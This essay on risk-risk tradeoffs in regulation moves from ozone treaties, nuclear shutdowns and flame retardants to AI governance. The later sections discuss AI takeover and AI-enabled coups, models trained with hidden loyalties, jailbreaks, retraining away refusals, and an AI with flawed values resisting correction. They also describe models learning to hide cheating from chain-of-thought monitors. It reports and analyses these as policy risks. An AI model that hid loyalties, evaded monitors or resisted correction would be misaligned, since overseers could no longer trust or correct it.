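In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later agreed to phase them out. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, long the standard gas in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Governments knew about this early, and in 1997 they listed HFCs among the gases to limit under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

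The figure is misleading on its own because CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced in cars, warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. The switch therefore reduced both ozone depletion and warming. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders et al., 2007) compared emissions under the treaty with scenarios in which CFC use had kept growing, and found that the treaty had already done far more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol's first targets were meant to do. In 2009 Velders and colleagues projected that, as more people bought air conditioners, HFC emissions in 2050 could have a warming effect equal to between 9% and 19% of that of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. This projection depended on a forecast of demand, although the heat-trapping properties of the gases are well measured.

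The ozone treaty therefore brought a large ancillary benefit first and a growing countervailing risk later. The risk is mainly a substitution, because ultraviolet light and a warmer climate both affect nearly everyone. It is also partly a transformation, because much of the warming will affect people not yet born.

Governments returned to the problem in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019 and commits them to cut HFCs by more than 80% over roughly three decades. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with uncontrolled growth in HFCs. Part of the delay was avoidable, because by 1993 a German manufacturer was already selling refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, which are flammable but have almost no effect on the climate. Some of the newest refrigerants may create another problem, because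 they break down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water.

### Reactors closed after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by the end of 2017. The target risk was a similar accident in Germany, and the predicted side effect was air pollution from the coal that would replace nuclear power.

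Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the result in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicts how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated where the extra smoke went and how many people it killed. Their 2019 working paper put the annual toll at about 1,100 additional deaths and the total annual cost at $12 billion. The 2022 published version lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths.

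Nobody can identify these deaths individually. The number depends on medical studies of how pollution affects mortality and on the assumption that Germany would otherwise have kept the reactors running, as its government had planned in 2010, both of which are reasonable. Jarvis and his co-authors also found that the closures would seem worthwhile only to a policymaker who greatly overestimated the danger of accidents.

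Japan took all its reactors offline and imported fossil fuel to replace them, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found a related effect in summer, when official campaigns to save electricity led people to use less air conditioning and mortality rose on extremely hot days.

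Neidell and his co-authors stress that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did, even counting deaths from the evacuation. That comparison is not quite the relevant one, because closing the other reactors could not undo the accident. The benefit of closure was the chance of avoiding another accident, and the authorities had just learned that they had underestimated tsunamis. A fair account would multiply that chance by the likely toll, and then ask whether safety work at the plants could have removed most of the danger sooner.

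Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, classify the earlier closure of Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant as a risk transfer. That fits if one counts all deaths alike. The German and Japanese cases are closer to risk transformations, because the danger changed from radiation to smoke and cold homes, and the victims often lived far from any reactor.

Japan was also better able than Germany to reverse its shutdowns. It had left most of its reactors standing, and since 2015 it has restarted some of them under stricter safety rules. Germany delayed closing its last three reactors by a few months during the 2022 energy crisis, but by then its operators had begun to dismantle most of the others.

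### One flame retardant after another

In 1975 California began requiring furniture foam to withstand a small open flame. Manufacturers across the United States met the test by adding chemicals, for many years mostly a mixture called pentaBDE. PentaBDE escapes into household dust and builds up in the body. A 2017 review by Juleen Lam and colleagues linked a tenfold increase in a child's exposure to a loss of about 3.7 IQ points. The European Union banned the mixture in 2004, and its American producer stopped making it at the end of that year.

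The furniture still had to pass the flame test. Heather Stapleton and colleagues (2012) analysed foam from 102 American sofas and found chlorinated tris, another flame retardant, in 24% of those bought before 2005 and 52% of the newer ones. Clothing makers had once used the same chemical in children's pyjamas, but only to replace a related compound that regulators had banned because it could damage DNA. They gave up chlorinated tris in the late 1970s after tests showed that it could damage DNA too. California listed it as a cause of cancer in 2011.

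The sofa study measured which chemicals people had in their homes, and the evidence that the replacement causes cancer comes largely from animals. No study shows whether the switch made people sicker or healthier overall. If all long-term illness from chemicals counts as one kind of harm, the switch was a risk offset, because the same families were exposed to both chemicals. The original flame test was a risk substitution, because it exchanged burns for possible illness.

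Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray (2012), in *Types of risk transformation*, interviewed scientists, regulators and campaigners about a group of flame retardants. The interviewees sometimes saw the shift from one risk to another as an accident, but often saw it as deliberate and useful to somebody. Busby and colleagues also note that swapping one chemical for another creates a tradeoff only if people insist on preventing fires with chemicals. California stopped insisting on this in 2013, when it replaced its open-flame test for furniture with a test for smouldering, the usual result of a dropped cigarette. Makers can pass the new test by using suitable fabrics without added chemicals. The federal government adopted it nationwide in 2021.

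### How common such tradeoffs are

Writers on side effects naturally choose cases where something went wrong, so a collection of cases cannot show how often this happens. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2008) examines the usual examples, including why regulators acted, why the measure created another risk, and how regulators could have avoided it. It found that only a small number were good examples of a tradeoff. In many cases a safer alternative had been available at the time, and in some the supposed harm had never occurred.

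Lofstedt and Schlag describe two of the rejected examples. Some critics had argued that banning asbestos in brake linings would lead to worse brakes and more road deaths, but Hansen and his co-authors found too little evidence for this. They also called the danger to workers who clean up toxic waste sites hypothetical, because there were no statistics on deaths or injuries from such work.

Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in *The precautionary principle and risk–risk tradeoffs* that their critics had chosen and described the cases badly, and that even the critics' data contained many tradeoffs "worthy of policy attention". On the brakes, they cited the longer discussion in their book and a 1991 federal court decision that had examined the question. They also have a point about the waste sites, since the critics' notes list two published studies that estimate deaths among clean-up workers,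 which is weaker evidence than a count but more than a hypothesis.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a genuine tradeoff. If a case doesn't count when an alternative was available, then HFCs hardly qualify, because hydrocarbon refrigerators existed, and neither does chlorinated tris. Graham and Wiener's definition includes any risk that a measure increases, whether or not regulators could have avoided it. The narrower definition is suited to asking whether protecting people from one risk must always increase another. The broader one is more useful for predicting what regulators will do, because an avoidable side effect harms people just as much when nobody avoids it. In practice the two sides give similar advice. Hansen and his co-authors also want regulators to look for tradeoffs and reduce them, but deny that the possibility of tradeoffs is a reason against precaution.

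A related review often comes up in this argument, although it answers a different question. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting against a danger that did not exist. They accepted a case only if regulators had imposed a binding measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Four cases passed:

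- an American decision to plant extra maize in 1971, for fear of a crop disease that did not return
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States

About a third of the 88 dangers turned out to be real, including acid rain. In another third the science was unsettled, so later evidence could raise the number of false alarms above four. In other cases no government had regulated anything, or critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

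A rule against a real danger can still have side effects, so a low rate of false alarms is little evidence about them. Hansen and Tickner put such tradeoffs in a separate category and give the example of nitrites in cured meat. Nitrites can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning nitrites, American regulators required bacon producers from 1978 to use less of them and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the harmful reaction. The meat industry eventually cut the nitrite left in its products to a fifth of the earlier level without losing the protection against botulism. This risk-superior move was possible because regulators took both dangers seriously.

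There is no reliable estimate of how often health and environmental rules create other risks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, written for the pro-market Mercatus Center, Abdukadirov (2013) considers side effects a serious problem but acknowledges that no study has measured how often regulators face them. A good study would examine the harms as well as the benefits of every major rule from a given period, much as Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues did for the benefits of clean-air rules. Until someone does this, analysts have no general rate to start from and must make the case for each side effect separately.

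### Foreseeing, measuring and undoing the harm

In all four cases, people still wanted what the restricted product had given them, whether electricity, cold food, cheap cars or furniture that did not burn. Anyone could have identified the likely side effect in advance by asking what people would use instead, and usually somebody did. The size of the effect was much harder to predict because it depended on how companies and households would react.

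People will still want what the most capable AI models can do, so restricting one way of building or using them will lead some developers and users to look for another. They may also go abroad. Lofstedt and Schlag recall that when the United States stopped logging in forests where the spotted owl lived, it imported wood pulp from less sustainable sources such as Siberia. AI development is less tied to a location than forestry is. Political side effects are harder to foresee, because they depend on what people who gain power decide to do with it.

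Measuring these side effects required many similar events and something to compare them with. Bento and colleagues had data on millions of accidents, and the economists who studied Japan could compare regions where prices rose by different amounts. Even with data of that quality, two careful studies of the fuel standards disagree about the direction of the effect. Analysts of AI policy can count some things, such as how long a rule delays new models or how many companies leave the market. But only a few companies build frontier models, and no group has used advanced AI to seize a government. Analysts will have to estimate the most serious side effects from historical comparison and explicit reasoning, and give wide ranges.

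Some measures are easy to reverse. After the outbreak of mad cow disease, English regulators made surgeons use disposable instruments to remove tonsils because they feared that reusable ones would spread the human form of the disease. Lofstedt and Schlag report several hundred cases of excess bleeding and one death, and the regulators withdrew the rule within a year. The harm appeared quickly, in hospitals that kept records, and the old instruments were still available.

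A temporary limit on AI training could be reversed, as Japan's reactor shutdown was, if its side effects showed up early and the equipment stayed intact. A measure that makes one company or government dominant could instead lock in that dominance. HFC producers could not block the Kigali Amendment, and some supported it because they had substitutes to sell. A dominant AI developer might be able to block such a correction, so before the measure took effect, someone else would need to hold the power to reverse it.

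## A single AI project and the concentration of power

Merging all frontier development into one project is the measure most likely to create a dominant AI developer. In the American version, the government would bring the leading companies' researchers, chips and models together under its direction, much as the Manhattan Project did with nuclear physicists. In the international version, several governments would jointly own the project. Either would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any paid work a person can. The main countervailing risk is a concentration of power, in which a few people gain control over decisions that others can no longer contest or reverse.

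### What a merger changes

Merging AI companies into a single project ends the race between them, so managers can spend an extra six months on testing without losing customers and investors to a rival. With all the companies' chips, the project can also build a longer lead over foreign rivals and use part of that lead for safety work when its models become dangerous. The model weights are also harder to steal, because there are fewer networks to defend and the government can lend its best security staff. Better security helps against racing as well as misuse, since a rival that steals the weights wipes out the lead.

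The same steps remove checks on the project. Competitors have the skill to find faults in a company's models and a reason to publicise them, but a merged project has no domestic competitors. Companies sell good models cheaply because customers could otherwise go elsewhere, whereas a monopolist can keep its best models to itself. Officials who might have regulated the companies would be running the project and inspecting their own work.

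### How much safety one project could buy

A simple model shows the possible gain from merging AI projects. If n independent projects each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe through misaligned AI, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 5, this is about 9.6%. Merging them into a single project with the same p would lower the chance to 2%, a reduction of almost four-fifths.

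Real projects are unlikely to fail independently, because frontier companies use similar training methods and a flaw in a standard method could affect all of them at once. If half of each project's 2% risk of failure comes from such a flaw, there is a 1% chance that all five fail together, and each also has about a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance of at least one failure then falls to 5.9%, so merging the projects would reduce the risk by less.

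| Cause of each project's 2% risk | Chance that at least one of five fails | Risk at which a single project is as dangerous as the five |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each project | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Half separate, half shared | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

The last column matters because a merger may change p. Without outsiders able to test its models, a project could miss faults that a rival would have found. If weaker scrutiny raised its risk from 2% to 9.6%, the merger would not reduce the overall risk even in the most favourable row. If the companies' failures had shared causes, a much smaller rise would cancel the benefit. But p could also fall to 1% if racing accounts for half of each company's risk, because a single project would have no competitors to race.

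The formula assumes that no failure can be stopped. If the other projects' AI could stop half of all failures in time, five independent projects would have only a 4.9% chance of an unstopped failure, while a lone project would have no other project's AI to stop its failures. The formula also leaves out foreign developers. With a sixth project abroad, also at 2% risk, merging the other five would cut the total risk from 11.4% to 4.0%. That gain would disappear if the merger alarmed the foreign government and it rushed its own project, raising that project's risk to 9.6%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the 2% is only an illustration.

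### Racing, security and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow the companies down without merging them, and teams inside one project may still race each other. They add that competition gives companies a reason to examine their rivals' models and publish safety research.

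Merging projects might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling chips, or shorten it through bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas. China could respond by merging its own projects, stepping up theft or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, but Hadshar and Davidson argue that a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop halfway and do that.

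Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a merger would reduce the risk of theft. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more valuable target, and attackers might start trying to steal from it earlier. Soviet spies stole the plutonium bomb's design from the Manhattan Project even though it was a single project under military guard. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

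They have less doubt that a merger would concentrate power, though how much would depend on the project's design. A government could let several companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But companies in a competitive market share their technology because they would otherwise go out of business, whereas a monopoly shares because of a rule that the people in control of the monopoly may be able to change.

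Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because of this danger, but stress that they are very uncertain. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest, among other options, a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then gives several companies models nearly as good as its best. They also suggest keeping the companies separate but making them ask a central body before training a much more capable model. Both are attempts at a risk-superior move, since they slow the race and leave more than one organisation with advanced AI.

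### The case for merging anyway

A thief needs to copy a frontier model only once, so security across companies is only as good as at the least secure one. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. A determined attacker would target the weakest. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the American government could supply strong security to several companies or require it of them, and that companies with so much money at stake would comply. They admit that they are not security experts and that perhaps only a single project could be secure enough. A government competent enough to protect several companies might also run a decent single project, and they note that if one arrangement would go well, the other probably would too.

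The other serious objection is that the risk of an AI takeover may be large enough to outweigh everything else. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and say that they doubt the objection but have not modelled it. Much depends on that figure, as a rough calculation shows if one assumes that a merger cuts takeover risk by a fifth and raises the risk of a coup from 5% to 10%. If takeover risk is 10%, the merger lowers it by two percentage points, which is less than the five-point increase in coup risk. If it is 50%, about what Paul Christiano expects should development continue at full speed, the reduction is ten points, twice the increase in coup risk.

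This treats the two outcomes as equally bad, so anyone who considers extinction worse than permanent tyranny should favour merging more strongly. But it also assumes that a merger would reduce takeover risk. Hadshar and Davidson doubt it would reduce that risk much, because they expect China to speed up. Someone who shares Christiano's fears therefore has a strong reason to support a merger only if it slows the race abroad as well as at home.

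### How a small group could seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Armies rarely attempt coups in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of each other. AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this protection in three ways.

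Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal to them alone. During an international crisis, for example, an army might hurriedly buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. Alignment training that makes AI better at following instructions also makes it more useful to such a leader. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that coup plotters would need only 10% of the forces to be loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing in the confusion. Past plotters have often won with a minority of troops by seizing the radio stations and announcing that the coup had already succeeded.

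AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of a company might order the AI systems that do its research to build a model that seems to serve the public but secretly serves him, and to hide the same loyalty in every later model, without any human employee having to know. Years later, the army might buy weapons designed or controlled by one of those models. Developers can already train a model to deceive its users, but in 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered such deception crude and easy to discover. Davidson also thinks it might be too difficult to get a hidden loyalty into every system in an automated army, because the army would use hundreds of different systems, and contractors and officers would check their designs.

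The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could put internal models far ahead of public ones. Developers will have good reasons to restrict dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or a president could demand an exemption. With millions of copies of a system better than any human expert, that person could hack military computers, develop weapons in secret, or outmanoeuvre opponents in elections and the courts.

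A merger makes all of this easier. Outsiders would no longer know enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the project's own checks would be unreliable if the AI running them had the same loyalties. An army with several suppliers could use one company's AI to monitor another's, but a merged project would be its only supplier. The project would also have no commercial reason to share its best models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which the first project to build superintelligence can disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Everyone else would regain power only if the project chose to give it back. This scenario is speculative, as the paper acknowledges, and depends on very rapid technological progress.

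Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high". In the AXRP interview, Davidson put it at 10% for the United States, about equal to his estimate for AI takeover, but called the figure "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, though these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether to go higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

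The country is now on course to have several companies developing AI under few constraints. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than that, and several well-regulated companies safer still. If a government merges the projects anyway, he and his co-authors want legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the result. They also want rules against using the AI for personal or party advantage, and authority divided so that no official can act alone. A leader who already controlled the project might override these rules, but Davidson and his co-authors reply that many people who would seize power are opportunists who act only if it is easy.

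### The Baruch Plan

No government has yet merged its AI industry, but in 1946 the United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology. In March of that year, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would control uranium mining and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own.

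The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch opened his speech by telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His main addition was that no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

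Within days, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order: states would ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a Soviet veto in the Security Council would have stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 essay, recounts how the commission dissolved in 1952 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers.

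A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan, since in 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Still, the plan's reception was surprisingly good. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though some of it may be cynical. For AI, the case is mainly evidence about whether such control is feasible. A country that leads in a technology has to persuade its rivals that it won't exploit them while it is ahead. Because the proposed authority never existed, nobody can know whether it would have abused its power.

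The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its government did not use this monopoly to rule the world or overthrow democracy at home. This is mildly reassuring about a single AI project. But nuclear weapons cannot do the work of soldiers and officials, so American leaders depended on other people as much as before. Despite this dependence, outside checks on the Manhattan Project had been weak. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

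### Designs that spread control

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed to keep the safety benefits of a monopoly without giving any one country control of it. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries vital to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Other countries that gave up frontier training would receive cheap access and a share of the equity.

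The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent provides most of the protection, because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes without any ally. The other founders would hold 15% of the equity, countries in good standing 10%, and later investors 23%, but companies that invested would get no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

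Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards resemble Acheson and Lilienthal's plan to spread nuclear plants across countries, and they are harder to remove than a clause in a charter. They are weakest once the AI is running, because the weights must then be decrypted somewhere, and a government could try to seize that site before its partners reacted.

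Forethought proposes the project tentatively and accepts that it would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The project would also speed up AI development by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The hope is that a bigger lead would leave more time to stop later, but the speedup would be a real drawback if the members then refused to stop. China could join but would not be a founder, so Beijing might see the project much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

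Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would spread ownership of AGI companies through the stock market. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. A single country might own up to about 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Rivals who expected to profit from the leading company would have somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom also prefers relying on property law, which courts have tested for centuries, to creating a new institution.

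To compare fairness, he uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that the world's shareholdings score about 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. The difference is small, and both arrangements are extremely unequal. The coefficient does not measure the risk of a coup, which depends on whether anyone can stop the people in charge.

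Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, although the choice makes a large difference to the risk of concentrated power. In the single-company version, governments would hinder the company's competitors and let it buy them, which would create the same monopoly as a state project, but with different owners. Bostrom calls the version with several companies "basically the status quo" and says he has no great conviction that it is right.

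### Concentration without a merger

Anthropic's recent stock-market listing shows how little control shareholders may get from investing. According to Anthropic (2026), the company and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, in a sale that closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share owned jointly by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

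Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the public's shares carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many the public buys. The public's votes decide the outcome only if most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders lose their special share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust's power has no end date. In October it had four trustees and one empty seat, so eleven people, the founders and trustees, had formal control of one of the world's leading AI developers. The two groups check each other to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

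Anthropic presents this structure as a safety measure. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and are supposed to balance profit against its public mission, and investors who wanted faster releases could not outvote them and the founders. So the company has made a small version of the same tradeoff, reducing commercial pressure by giving a few people more power. Its choice is fairly common in business. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American stock-market listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and Bostrom notes that small groups hold the controlling stakes in Google's parent company and Meta.

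Power over AI is already concentrated, so the countervailing risk of a merger is the further concentration it would cause. The group of officials in charge of a national project would hardly be larger than Anthropic's eleven. But Anthropic has to compete with OpenAI and Google, whose engineers can test its public models and whose products its customers can buy instead. A merger would end this competition even if just as many people were in charge.

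## Side effects of alignment techniques

Alignment training does not change who owns AI, and companies can do it without new laws. Its side effects come from changes in how AI systems and their developers behave. A system that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones. If developers penalize visible signs of cheating, a model may learn to hide its cheating. When a new technique makes fast development less dangerous, companies may speed up.

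### Obedience to a bad operator

The most detailed argument that alignment can increase misuse comes from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?* They consider a future AGI far better than humans at all intellectual work, and reason roughly as follows:

1. Such a system could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a strong reason to try.
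3. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with.
4. Some of those people may have malicious or thoughtless goals, and the AGI would make them powerful enough to dominate everyone else.
5. Nobody could carry out such a plan with an AGI that did not reliably do what they wanted.
6. Success at alignment therefore makes an AI takeover less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely.

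Critics of the second premise say that moderate power is enough for most goals and that seizing more has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system would lose little by seizing power, and that more power always helps with some goals, such as maximising pleasure. Another objection is that training may produce a set of habits suited to particular situations instead of a single goal to maximise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that seeking power could be one of those habits, and that anything worth calling AGI would be able to plan. They consider the premise credible but not established. If it is false, alignment prevents fewer takeovers, and any misuse it enables is harder to justify.

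The third premise does not specify whose goals count. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because an AGI could in principle be aligned with the interests of everyone it could harm. They still think alignment and preventing misuse are likely to conflict in practice, because a person with enough access could retrain such a system to serve narrower goals.

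The fifth premise needs care because misuse does not require complete alignment. A partly aligned system might obey well enough to carry out one devastating attack and still be unsafe to leave running. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as people change their minds. Someone who has to keep revising a plot that lasts years needs dynamic alignment, but so does an honest developer who wants to correct a mistake in the system's goals.

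Only part of this misuse risk is a side effect of safety work. Companies would make AI controllable even if nobody feared a takeover, because customers pay for systems that follow instructions. The countervailing risk of alignment research is therefore only the misuse risk from the additional control it provides.

### Comparing the techniques

How much a technique helps a bad actor depends largely on who can use it. The table summarises Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's assessment of four approaches.

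| Approach | What it does | Who could exploit it | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewards answers that people or another model rate highly | Anyone able to train the model further | Raises it by making the model more helpful; training in refusal offsets part of this |
| Representation engineering | Inserts patterns into the model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Anyone who holds the weights | Raises it, because the same method can make the model less honest |
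| Corrigibility | Makes the system accept changes to its goals | Anyone able to make the changes | Raises it, because they can give the system any goal |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Few direct routes | Lowers it |

Companies use feedback to train models to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can remove the tendency to refuse while leaving the model helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if it had no training in refusal. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022), which introduced a method in which a model supplies the feedback, acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

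Developers can retrain a model directly instead of jailbreaking it, and so can a government that coerces them or a thief who steals the weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the most straightforward route to misuse, and they want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers as well as by its users.

Unlike the other techniques, robustness stabilises a system's behaviour without giving anyone a new way to steer it. But a very robust system with badly chosen goals is hard to redirect. AI control, another promising approach, limits and monitors a model on the assumption that it may be misaligned.

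The assessment is based on reasoning about a few techniques, and nobody has measured how much any of them increases misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment. A technique that makes misuse somewhat easier may still be worth using if it prevents enough takeovers.

### Loyalty to an operator, the law or ethics

If an official ordered a government's AI agents to break into the opposition's computers before an election, agents trained only to obey would do it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed by them would be far more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people, who sometimes refuse illegal orders. Pure obedience lets the operator correct the system at any time, but it offers no protection against a bad operator.

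O'Keefe and his co-authors propose agents that are loyal to their operators only within the law, so they would refuse to break into the computers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, traces the idea to the law of agency, under which employees must obey the law even when acting for someone else. Earlier proposals required programmers to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read laws as written, look up changes and reason about how they apply. A legislature could then change what the agents will do by passing a law, without asking the company to retrain them. Legislatures and courts would set the agents' limits instead of the operator, which is a large gain where those institutions are independent.

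Legal alignment protects people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controls the legislature can legalize a break-in before ordering it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote existing laws for people. Some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI agents do them at great speed or in huge numbers. Large numbers of agents might also learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Many offences depend on the offender's intent, a concept that courts cannot easily apply to a machine.

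An AI trained in broad ethics could refuse to carry out a break-in even if a legislature had approved it. Such training gives the widest protection against misuse, but it makes it less certain that the AI can be corrected. If training gives the AI slightly wrong values, it may treat an attempt to fix them as another harmful order and resist.

Developers can reduce this conflict by building models that can refuse to help with an order but still let people switch them off or retrain them. People can then correct a model's mistakes, and an operator who cannot change the model cannot make it help with an order it refuses. However, the company that trained the model can train the refusal away.

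### Penalties that teach concealment

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers can have another program read this text and flag signs of bad intent. Models that cheat during training, for example, have written things like "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the text can be informative. Models need it as working memory on hard problems, and they often write their thoughts down on easier ones too. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so models have little reason to make their reasoning look good.

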